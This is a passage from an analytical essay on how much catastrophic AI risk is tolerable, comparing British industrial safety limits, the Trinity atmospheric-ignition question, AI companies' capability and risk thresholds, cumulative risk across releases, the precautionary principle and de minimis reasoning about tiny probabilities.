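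It also passes only narrowly. The risk would exceed the limit if the average toll were above about 12% of humanity, instead of the minimum of 10%, and would be eight times the limit if everyone died. On the experts' forecast for rapid AI progress, even the minimum risk is twice the limit. Under the British rules, the duty to take further precautions is strongest for risks just below the limit.

The limits for mass-death accidents are much stricter because they account for how many people share the risk. HSE wrote its individual limit for people living around a plant. If 10,000 people live there, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 each means one expected death a year. Applied to eight billion people, the same limit would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year. Along the simplest mass-death line, frequency multiplied by deaths is always one hundredth of a death a year, while the test case comes to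 at least 650,000.

The figure of 1 in 80 billion deserves little weight. HSE warns that its limit may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, let alone a global catastrophe. If the line started from Canvey's 1,500 casualties instead of 50 deaths, the limit would be thirty times higher. But the test case fails even without extending the line, because the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people is four times what Britain allows for an accident that kills 50.

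### Trinity

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider how large a chance of destroying the world they would accept. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might cause nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

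Compton discussed the decision in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculations gave a slightly lower figure, so the work went on, and the bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. The limit was lenient if one also counts everyone who would have been born later.

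It is doubtful that anyone ever calculated such a probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied it in 1976 and wrote that ignition was impossible. The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test, and doesn't contain a probability either.

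The 1946 report compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The loss is greater at every temperature, even if nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed likely. The margin shrinks as the temperature rises, to a factor of about 1.6 at its narrowest, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air that much. The reaction Teller had feared would therefore die out if the report's physics was right, but the comparison didn't establish how likely that was. The report ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

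A calculation can support a figure as low as three in a million only if calculations of its kind go wrong less often than that. Los Alamos's calculations went wrong more often. In 1954 its Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

Even if only a tenth of the test case's 2% is a chance of extinction, that is 2,000 in a million, nearly 700 times the limit Compton would reportedly have accepted.

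### Limits for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit for AI that is stricter than Compton's. Commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, Russell asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million. Russell compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is tighter than any of the nuclear figures above, but so it should be, since a reactor accident cannot end humanity. (A limit can also come from weighing extinction against AI's benefits, as with the "Faust parameter" of another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson: the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept for them.)

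The risk in the test case is about 80,000 times Russell's limit. It includes disasters that people cause deliberately with AI as well as loss of control, but even if loss of control accounted for just 1% of the risk, that part alone would be about 800 times the limit.

AI companies haven't adopted a limit of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable, but the commitment lets them define that point by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues call this a capability threshold. A company might, for example, add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead cap the probability of harm. It might, for instance, forbid any release that raises the chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

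Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because people care about harm rather than capability as such. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also stop a company from unknowingly being stricter about biological weapons than about cyberattacks. A company that commits to a number in advance also has less room to persuade itself later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

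Companies base their thresholds on capabilities because they can test them. A laboratory can give a model a virology exam or have it attack a simulated computer network. To estimate the probability of deaths from the results, the laboratory would also need to know how many people want to commit such an attack, what else they lack, and how well society would defend itself. Governments hold much of that information, and there are few past incidents from which to estimate the rest. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to estimate the risk as low, which is easy when there is little evidence.

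The proxy is reasonable but incomplete. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help anyone design one. But the same capability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one its developer monitors, and more dangerous in a world without vaccines than in one with them.

Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable. It would then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to deaths, find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit, and set the capability threshold there. Speed limits work in much the same way, since police can measure a driver's speed but not the driver's chance of killing someone. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform decisions but not to determine them.

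Most frontier AI companies have not specified how much risk they would tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often leave out what determines its likelihood. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company's threshold corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Companies also often omit a safety margin and rarely say how to add up the separate risks of one model. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for all airlines and aircraft makers.

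*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises companies to set "good, not perfect" capability thresholds without waiting for reliable probabilities, and to err on the side of safety. It says a company should act when a model "substantially" increases someone's ability to do harm, before the increase becomes severe. For models that anyone can download, the threshold might be halfway to a human expert's ability. Companies should disregard safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can get around nearly all of them. If a test's margin of error includes the intolerable level, the company should run a larger test.

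A company could follow this advice immediately, but nobody can say how much it would improve safety. A limit set halfway to an expert's level may be far too strict or not nearly strict enough, and only an estimate of risk could show which.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to supply such estimates. It begins with the companies' rules on cyberattacks, which differ widely. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating an attack from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's describes an outcome, additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

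Anterola and colleagues convert these rules into a common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust for how widely the company releases the model. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require restricting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions and offer the result as an illustration.

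The proposed minimum standard for cyberattacks is a capability threshold, which would require extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In tests of models from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model from before 2026 had done so. For AI that automates AI research, the proposal is to watch for a jump in the pace of progress. The proposal gives no number for biological weapons because there was too little evidence to support one.

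The method works best for cyberattacks, where there are decades of losses to learn from, but it fails for biological weapons, which are a more obvious way to kill a tenth of humanity. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate catastrophic AI risk the way Britain regulates nuclear power.

### Whether borrowed limits fit AI

Limits from other industries could be too strict for AI. Britain forbids any risk above its upper limit, whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. That is sensible for a chemical plant, because the country can make the chemicals elsewhere or do without them. But AI might prevent more deaths than it causes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes this point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

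A regulator could allow more risk from a more useful technology, as Starr's findings suggest, but would need a way to measure usefulness. Maritime regulators used revenue, calculating aviation's risk per dollar of revenue and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue leaves out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

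The case that the borrowed limits are too lenient is stronger. People can in principle move away from a chemical plant, but not from a global catastrophe. After an industrial accident, survivors can claim compensation and regulators can tighten the rules. An accident that kills a tenth of humanity might leave no regulator able to tighten them, and extinction would leave no regulators at all.

Meeting the British limits was also never meant to show, by itself, that a risk is under control. HSE says that the limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Construction is one of the country's more dangerous trades, yet its workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers. Risks are kept down mainly by the duty to keep reducing them. For AI, the test case's narrow pass on individual risk is therefore only weak evidence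 that companies are careful enough. A British inspector would also want to know which precautions they had declined to take, and why.

### Risks that add up

A limit on the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a regulator allowed every new AI model to carry a 2% chance of catastrophe. After 35 releases, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

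| Chance of catastrophe allowed per release | Releases until survival is less likely than not | Chance of catastrophe over 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 87% |
| 1% | 69 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 1% |
| 3 in a million | about 231,000 | 0.03% |

These figures are calculated as if the risk from each release were independent, which may overstate the total risk. If every company relies on the same safety method, which either works or doesn't, a long run of safe releases is evidence that it works, and the total risk grows more slowly. The figures may also understate the risk, since each generation of models is more capable than the last and so may be more dangerous.

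Risk also adds up across companies. If five companies contributed equally to the test case, each would create a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 6,000. Each would meet the British limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident with 50 deaths, but the industry as a whole would exceed it fourfold.

Many AI companies make the problem worse by measuring marginal risk, which is how much danger a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the risk from models already on the market, it rises with every release. Twenty models that each add a tenth of a percentage point would together add two points, as much as the entire risk in the test case, yet each would look harmless compared with the one before. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total could grow without anyone detecting it.

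British nuclear regulators had the same difficulty. In 1988 HSE suggested limiting a whole programme of modern reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had decided that it could not say how many reactors would be too many, because competing utilities would propose power stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. HSE therefore applied its limit to each plant, though it recognised that the public faces the combined risk of all of them.

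Aviation regulators avoided the problem within a single aircraft by setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it among the possible failures. The same could be done for AI. If the industry makes ten major releases a year, there will be about 245 by the end of 2050, and keeping the total risk to 2% would mean limiting each release to about a 1 in 12,000 chance of catastrophe. Keeping the yearly risk to 1 in a million would lower that limit to 1 in 10 million.

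Somebody would have to divide that allowance among rival companies and block further releases once it was used up. Anterola and colleagues found no existing law that could enforce even a shared minimum standard. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, however lenient that framework is.

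## Precaution when probabilities are unreliable

Calculating an expected loss or applying a tolerability limit requires a probability, and people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Supporters of the precautionary principle think people should guard against a serious danger even before anyone can reliably estimate its probability. By this standard, a government that waits for a reliable estimate before acting shows too little concern.

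The precautionary principle goes back at least to German environmental laws of the 1970s, as Sandin, Peterson and colleagues note in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002). Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to how often officials had ignored early warnings of damage that prompt action could have prevented.

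### Choosing, proving and believing

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of rule that people call the precautionary principle. The first is a rule for choosing actions, such as banning a pesticide rather than continuing to spray it. The second governs the procedure for reaching a decision. The Rio wording belongs here because it excludes one excuse for delay without settling what to do. A burden of proof also belongs here, since it determines who loses the argument when the evidence is inconclusive. The third is a rule about what to believe. For example, it might bar a regulator from accepting that a chemical is safe until the evidence meets a high standard. The regulator could still license the chemical because its benefits were large.

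The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold and recommended a delay. "When do you want me to launch – next April?" a NASA manager replied. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the seven people on board died. NASA should have had to show that the launch was safe, but the burden in effect fell on the engineers to prove it was dangerous.

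Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the greater the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A captain who hears of icebergs should keep watch for them even if a collision seems unlikely. Price was replying to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to AI's present harms. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside. Courts and hospitals also treat one kind of error as worse than the other. A court would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one, and an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

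This is a strong argument for paying attention to a risk, but a weaker one for restraint. A captain can post a lookout with little effort, while stopping the ship for the night delays the voyage by hours, so it is reasonable to want more evidence before stopping. Price also suggests a crude ceiling for the risk from AI, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights. The ceiling is hard to apply because nobody has said what in AI corresponds to a flight.

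### The best worst case

The simplest precautionary rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it in every decision would be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job, however safe flying is.

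The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls's theory of justice, therefore restricted the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Decision-makers should choose the best worst case only when four conditions hold together:

- They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in outcomes they cannot accept.
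- Those outcomes are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Harsanyi's traveller, who has good accident statistics and a strong interest in the better job, fails this test. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) clarifies the condition about probabilities. They can't be missing altogether, because evidence that makes an outcome realistic also supports some probability for it, however rough. Gardiner's rule is therefore for people whose probabilities are unreliable.

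For AI, the condition about gains is the most problematic. Someone who is healthy, comfortable and content may care little about what advanced AI could add, but someone with a disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal. Gardiner's rule doesn't apply to that second person, even if the other three conditions hold.

Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, defends a narrower version that doesn't require people to be indifferent to gains. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and risks with known odds differ from uncertainties without them. The first two reasons concern human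 failings, so they would justify more caution even for someone who fully accepts the expected-loss standard.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes treating precaution against irreversible harms like buying a financial option. A regulator who doesn't yet know how bad or how likely a harm is pays now to keep the ability to prevent it later. With AI, a government might set up the legal powers and technical means to halt a training run before deciding whether to use them.

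### Risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further and reject cost-benefit analysis for one class of dangers. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler loses everything and can't keep betting, or a species dies out. Taking small risks of ruin repeatedly makes ruin nearly certain, so the argument that one such risk is acceptable "just this once" fails because it would justify the next one equally well.

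Taleb and his co-authors also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, since it destroys everything that would have followed. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. On their view, regulators therefore need to establish whether an activity's harm could spread through the whole system, rather than how likely the harm is. If it could spread that far, the activity's proponents must show with near-certainty that the activity is safe. Taleb and his co-authors leave nuclear power to ordinary risk management as long as it stays small in scale, because an accident does local damage. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed beyond anyone's control.

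On this view, as on Weitzman's, doubts about the science are a reason for more caution, so someone who distrusts climate models should worry more about climate change.

Repeatedly taking a risk of ruin makes ruin inevitable only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin is just under 2%, however many years pass. So if a dangerous period is short and safety improves quickly, taking some risk doesn't make ruin inevitable.

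If extinction counts as infinite harm and every option carries some chance of it, every option is infinitely bad and the calculation can't rank them. Nordhaus found the same difficulty in Weitzman's dismal theorem. The standard of near-certainty about safety may also be impossible to meet. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for three decades without global ruin, but Taleb and colleagues compare taking reassurance from such a record to a Russian roulette player's confidence after surviving a few rounds. They would accept only a very long record of safety, which no new technology can have.

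Their argument also covers only part of the test case. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst event in recorded history, but the survivors could rebuild. Only the chance of extinction within the 2%, whatever its size, calls for separate treatment.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

For many decisions, the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat such cases differently from known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No single probability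 for black explains both choices, which seem to reflect a dislike of betting on unknown odds.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that make sense of this dislike. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, and the evidence puts its probability between 0.1% and 10%. A safeguard that eliminates the danger costs $7 trillion. Without it, the expected loss is between $0.1 trillion and $10 trillion, so the safeguard may or may not be worth its price.

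| How to use the range | Probability that results | Expected loss without the safeguard | Buy it for $7 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the midpoint | 5.05% | $5.05 trillion | No |
| Take the worst end | 10% | $10 trillion | Yes |
| Weight the worst end 80% and the best end 20% | 8.02% | $8.02 trillion | Yes |
| Weight a best estimate of 2% at half and the worst end at half | 6% | $6 trillion | No |
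| Weight a best estimate of 2% at a quarter and the worst end at three quarters | 8% | $8 trillion | Yes |

Taking the worst end means choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. The rule that mixes the two ends takes its weights from a person's pessimism. The one that starts from a best estimate takes them from how far the person trusts that estimate, and here it favours the safeguard when that trust is below 37.5%. (Even the midpoint is less neutral than it looks. Measured by ratios, the middle of the range is 1%, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top.)

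These rules differ from plain maximin, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Plain maximin would justify paying $99 trillion for a safeguard that eliminated the risk of a $100 trillion disaster, even if the danger almost certainly didn't exist. But it would reject a safeguard that only halved the risk, because the worst outcome would then be the catastrophe plus the cost of the safeguard. This makes plain maximin nearly useless for AI, where no available measure would bring the risk to zero. Someone who used the worst end of the probability range would pay up to $5 trillion to halve the risk.

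Many economists and some philosophers think that probability ranges are unnecessary. Hopster quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that people should give each event the best probability they can and then weigh costs and benefits as usual. Hopster replies that such guesses make the result look more precise than it is, and that analysts who insist on precise figures tend to leave out the worst outcomes because those are the hardest to quantify. Cost is a good argument for Broome's view, because a government that always acts on the highest probability in the range will usually overpay. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0.1% and 10%, it would be willing to pay about twice what protection was worth on average. Overpaying is easier to justify for the few dangers that could end a society than as a general policy.

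Caution may not depend on doubt about the probability. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, contrasts pessimism about unknown probabilities with a general policy of giving bad outcomes extra weight, and considers the policy a better basis for precaution. If forecasting improved until everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 2%, a person who was cautious only because of doubt would go back to the expected-loss rule, while a person who gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would remain cautious.

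### The charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson was one of the five authors who defended the principle in 2002. Four years later, Peterson published a proof that it is incoherent as a rule for choosing actions, though it might still guide beliefs. The proof combines four requirements:

- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad "fatal" outcome, and neither chance is negligible, choose the other act.
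- Trade-offs: some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for any worsening of the odds among ordinary outcomes.
- Dominance: an act that turns out at least as well as another in every possible case is not worse.
- Order: people can rank all their options consistently.

No rule can satisfy all four. Peterson thought the last three were reasonable and concluded that precaution had to go.

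Boyer-Kassem replies that the proof assumes people can list every possible outcome, whereas precaution may matter most when they can't. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, nobody would have listed ozone loss among the chemicals' possible effects. Boyer-Kassem also argues that a believer in precaution would reject the requirement about trade-offs, because the principle holds that some outcomes are too bad to accept in exchange for ordinary benefits.

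Finally, Peterson's version of precaution is poor because it counts only the most likely way each act could end in disaster. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair method kills the team if a particular part has failed, which has a 20% chance. Another kills them if any of five other faults is present. Each of these has a 10% chance, and no two faults can occur together. Peterson's version favors the second method because 10% is lower than 20%, even though that method has a 50% chance of killing the team.

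The repair example shows that Peterson didn't refute precaution in general. Rejecting all trade-offs is a harder defence to accept, because it means that no benefit, however large, could justify even a modest increase in the chance of a catastrophe. The rules for ranges avoid this problem because they rank every option and allow a large enough benefit to outweigh a higher chance of disaster. For the same reason, they don't satisfy Peterson's requirement of precaution. They do conflict with a different axiom of standard decision theory, as Ellsberg's bettors do.

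### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without evidence that harm is likely, "leads in no directions at all". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both, along with everything in between.

Taleb and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle applies only to risks of ruin. Crossing a road can kill the person crossing but not the rest of humanity, so the principle doesn't rule it out. This reply works well when only one option could lead to ruin, but it is less convincing when the cautious option has dangers too. They reject the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they prefer removing a threat to adding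 a new technology to counter it. But a country that stopped developing AI might leave its development to a less careful country, or lack a defence against an engineered pandemic. If those dangers are also catastrophic, restricting the principle to catastrophes doesn't settle which option to avoid.

A better reply is to require proportionality. Hopster adopts a version from the philosopher Daniel Steel, in which a precaution must not be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent and should have as few side effects as possible. Sandin and colleagues argue similarly that precaution increases danger only when people consider too few of the consequences, a mistake that would undermine any decision rule. Proportionality answers Sunstein, but it brings the principle closer to cost-benefit analysis because it requires comparing the dangers on each side. The principle remains distinctive because poor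 evidence doesn't excuse delay and the worst realistic outcomes get more weight in the comparison.

### How much evidence is enough

Critics also complain that any imaginable harm would trigger the principle. Taking tomorrow off work might start a world war through some chain of accidents, and so might going to work. Sandin, the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson and their colleagues illustrate the objection with a hypothetical food colouring that it would be absurd to ban, because its chance of giving a person cancer over a lifetime is 1 in 10¹⁹.

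They answer that they could find no authoritative version of the principle so extreme. The principle lowers the standard of proof but doesn't abolish it. Swedish chemicals law from 1985, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before authorities took precautions. They admit that most versions don't specify how much evidence is needed, and that supporters ought to fix this. One remedy is to combine precaution with the de minimis principle, which allows people to ignore risks below some very small size.

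Hopster explains how requiring a minimum of evidence can fit with the idea that worse harms need less proof. The size of a danger lowers the standard of proof only after the evidence for it has passed the minimum. The fear that 5G phone networks damage health doesn't reach that minimum, so the number of people who would be affected is irrelevant.

In 2015, Carter and Peterson pointed out a puzzle about applying such a minimum to unreliable evidence. Suppose a model gives an ice sheet an 18% chance of collapsing, but scientists think the model is only 10% likely to be right. Multiplying the two gives 1.8%. The less they trust the model, the smaller the danger appears, although uncertainty was supposed to be a reason for caution. Hopster accepts the multiplication, provided that the outcome is the worst realistic one. That seems incomplete, because the ice sheet might collapse even if the model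 is wrong, so the total chance is at least 1.8%. Likewise, refuting one argument that AI is dangerous doesn't show that AI is safe.

A minimum standard of evidence is also hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a case meets it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that have a significant probability of being sentient. Hopster suggests some signs that a danger is realistic: scientists understand how it could come about, independent lines of evidence point to it, experts agree, or something similar has happened before. AI catastrophe has no precedent, but many leading researchers in the field take it seriously, and the median expert estimate of its probability is 2%. By these signs, it is a much more realistic danger than the 5G fears or the imaginary food colouring.

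### The test case under precaution

A government that acts on the highest credible probability has to decide which estimates are credible. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies at least a 10% chance of the test case's catastrophe by 2050. If 10% is the highest credible estimate, a measure that removes one hundredth of the risk is worth $330 billion to Americans instead of $66 billion, on the same assumptions as before about the value of a life and the death toll. If the government also accepts as credible the view that disaster is nearly certain, the same measure is worth more than $3 trillion. Agreeing on the highest credible estimate may be just as hard as agreeing on the best one.

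Assigning a burden of proof is more practical because it doesn't require a probability. A company that wants to train or release a more capable model would have to present evidence that the model is safe, and critics wouldn't have to prove it dangerous. The physicists at Los Alamos accepted a similar burden when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much proof of safety they require. Taleb and his co-authors require near-certainty when ruin is possible. No company can offer that for the most capable models, so this standard would stop their development. A proportionate version would require more evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. A company that lets anyone download a model can't recall it, so it should have to provide more evidence than a company that keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it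 off.

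## Ignoring very small probabilities

Under the de minimis principle, very small risks should be ignored, so a sufficiently unlikely catastrophe can deserve no concern, however terrible it would be. Smith (2022) introduces the principle in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* with the example of a cook who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient and probably doesn't weigh the chance of killing someone on the way. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles, and regulators follow a similar idea when they call some risks "broadly acceptable".

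### The coin game and the mugger

The principle began with a gambling puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the puzzle in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings. Since the game could go on for any number of tosses, the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who looked only at expected winnings would pay any price to play, although three players in four win $4 or less.

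Bernoulli himself suggested in a letter of 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, which Buffon thought such a man didn't fear. A player who ignores every outcome with a probability below that cut-off would value the game at $13.

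The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that because people live only once, they have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make their lives go badly, even if a tiny chance of a huge gain makes its average result excellent. Monton would pay $50 to play Bernoulli's game. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, this implies a cut-off of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. Such a large gap suggests that there is little to guide the choice of a cut-off.

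Pascal's mugging is a newer puzzle that doesn't depend on infinite sums. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which Kosonen (2022) retells in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. In Smith's version, the stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike that kills billions unless the victim hands over a wallet. Suppose the victim thinks the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and that the strike would kill eight billion people. Refusing then causes eight expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the victim should pay up to $80 million to prevent them, so handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

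In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain, modest one. Most people find this absurd. Much of the appeal of ignoring chances as small as one in a billion is that it lets the victim in Pascal's mugging refuse to hand over a wallet in return for an implausible promise of an enormous reward.

### Fifty thousand good trades

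Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He keeps offering new tickets, each giving ten times as many years as the last, with a 0.1% lower chance of working.

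| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. But a person who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year of life for a tiny chance of a much longer one, and will almost certainly die that night.

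Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles has this kind of problem. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it. Then from any ticket there is a better one with a slightly smaller chance, and from that one a better one still. Enough of these steps will bring the chance as close to zero as anyone likes. If A is better than B whenever A beats something that beats B (a property called transitivity), the last ticket must be better than the first. There are only three ways to respond:

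- A reckless theory accepts the conclusion, and prefers a minute chance of a vast prize to a certain good one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects one of the steps. At some point it refuses to accept a slightly smaller chance of winning, however much the prize grows.
- A non-transitive theory accepts every step but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

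A cut-off is a form of timidity. Someone who uses Buffon's cut-off would accept the first 9,205 trades and reject the next, even though it is no worse than the others. The cut-off also doesn't help much, because by then the person has swapped a guaranteed year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a longer life.

The argument also applies to harms. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse again. If the steps continue for long enough, a minute chance of an immense disaster becomes worse than a certain death. But for people who count only those now alive, ten tenfold steps would take the toll past the whole population of the world, when the chance is still 99%. The paradox is most troubling for those who also count future generations, because the number of future people has no obvious limit.

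Philosophers disagree about which option is least bad. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, partly because the alternatives make people's decisions depend on distant events that they can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas explain how this happens when timidity comes from a ceiling on how good the world can be. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be near the ceiling, in which case lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly improve it. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that fanatics face many of the same difficulties as moderates. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that a range of attitudes can be rational, and that only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite are irrational. That seems the most sensible position, but it means that logic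 alone won't determine a cut-off.

### One risk at a time, or all together

It is also hard to say what a cut-off should apply to. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that there is no good answer. If people apply it to each risk separately, they may ignore a death that is almost certain. Suppose a factory's fumes give each of a million neighbours a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Each of those chances is well below Buffon's cut-off, but the fumes would kill about ten people on average, and the chance that nobody dies is only 1 in 22,000.

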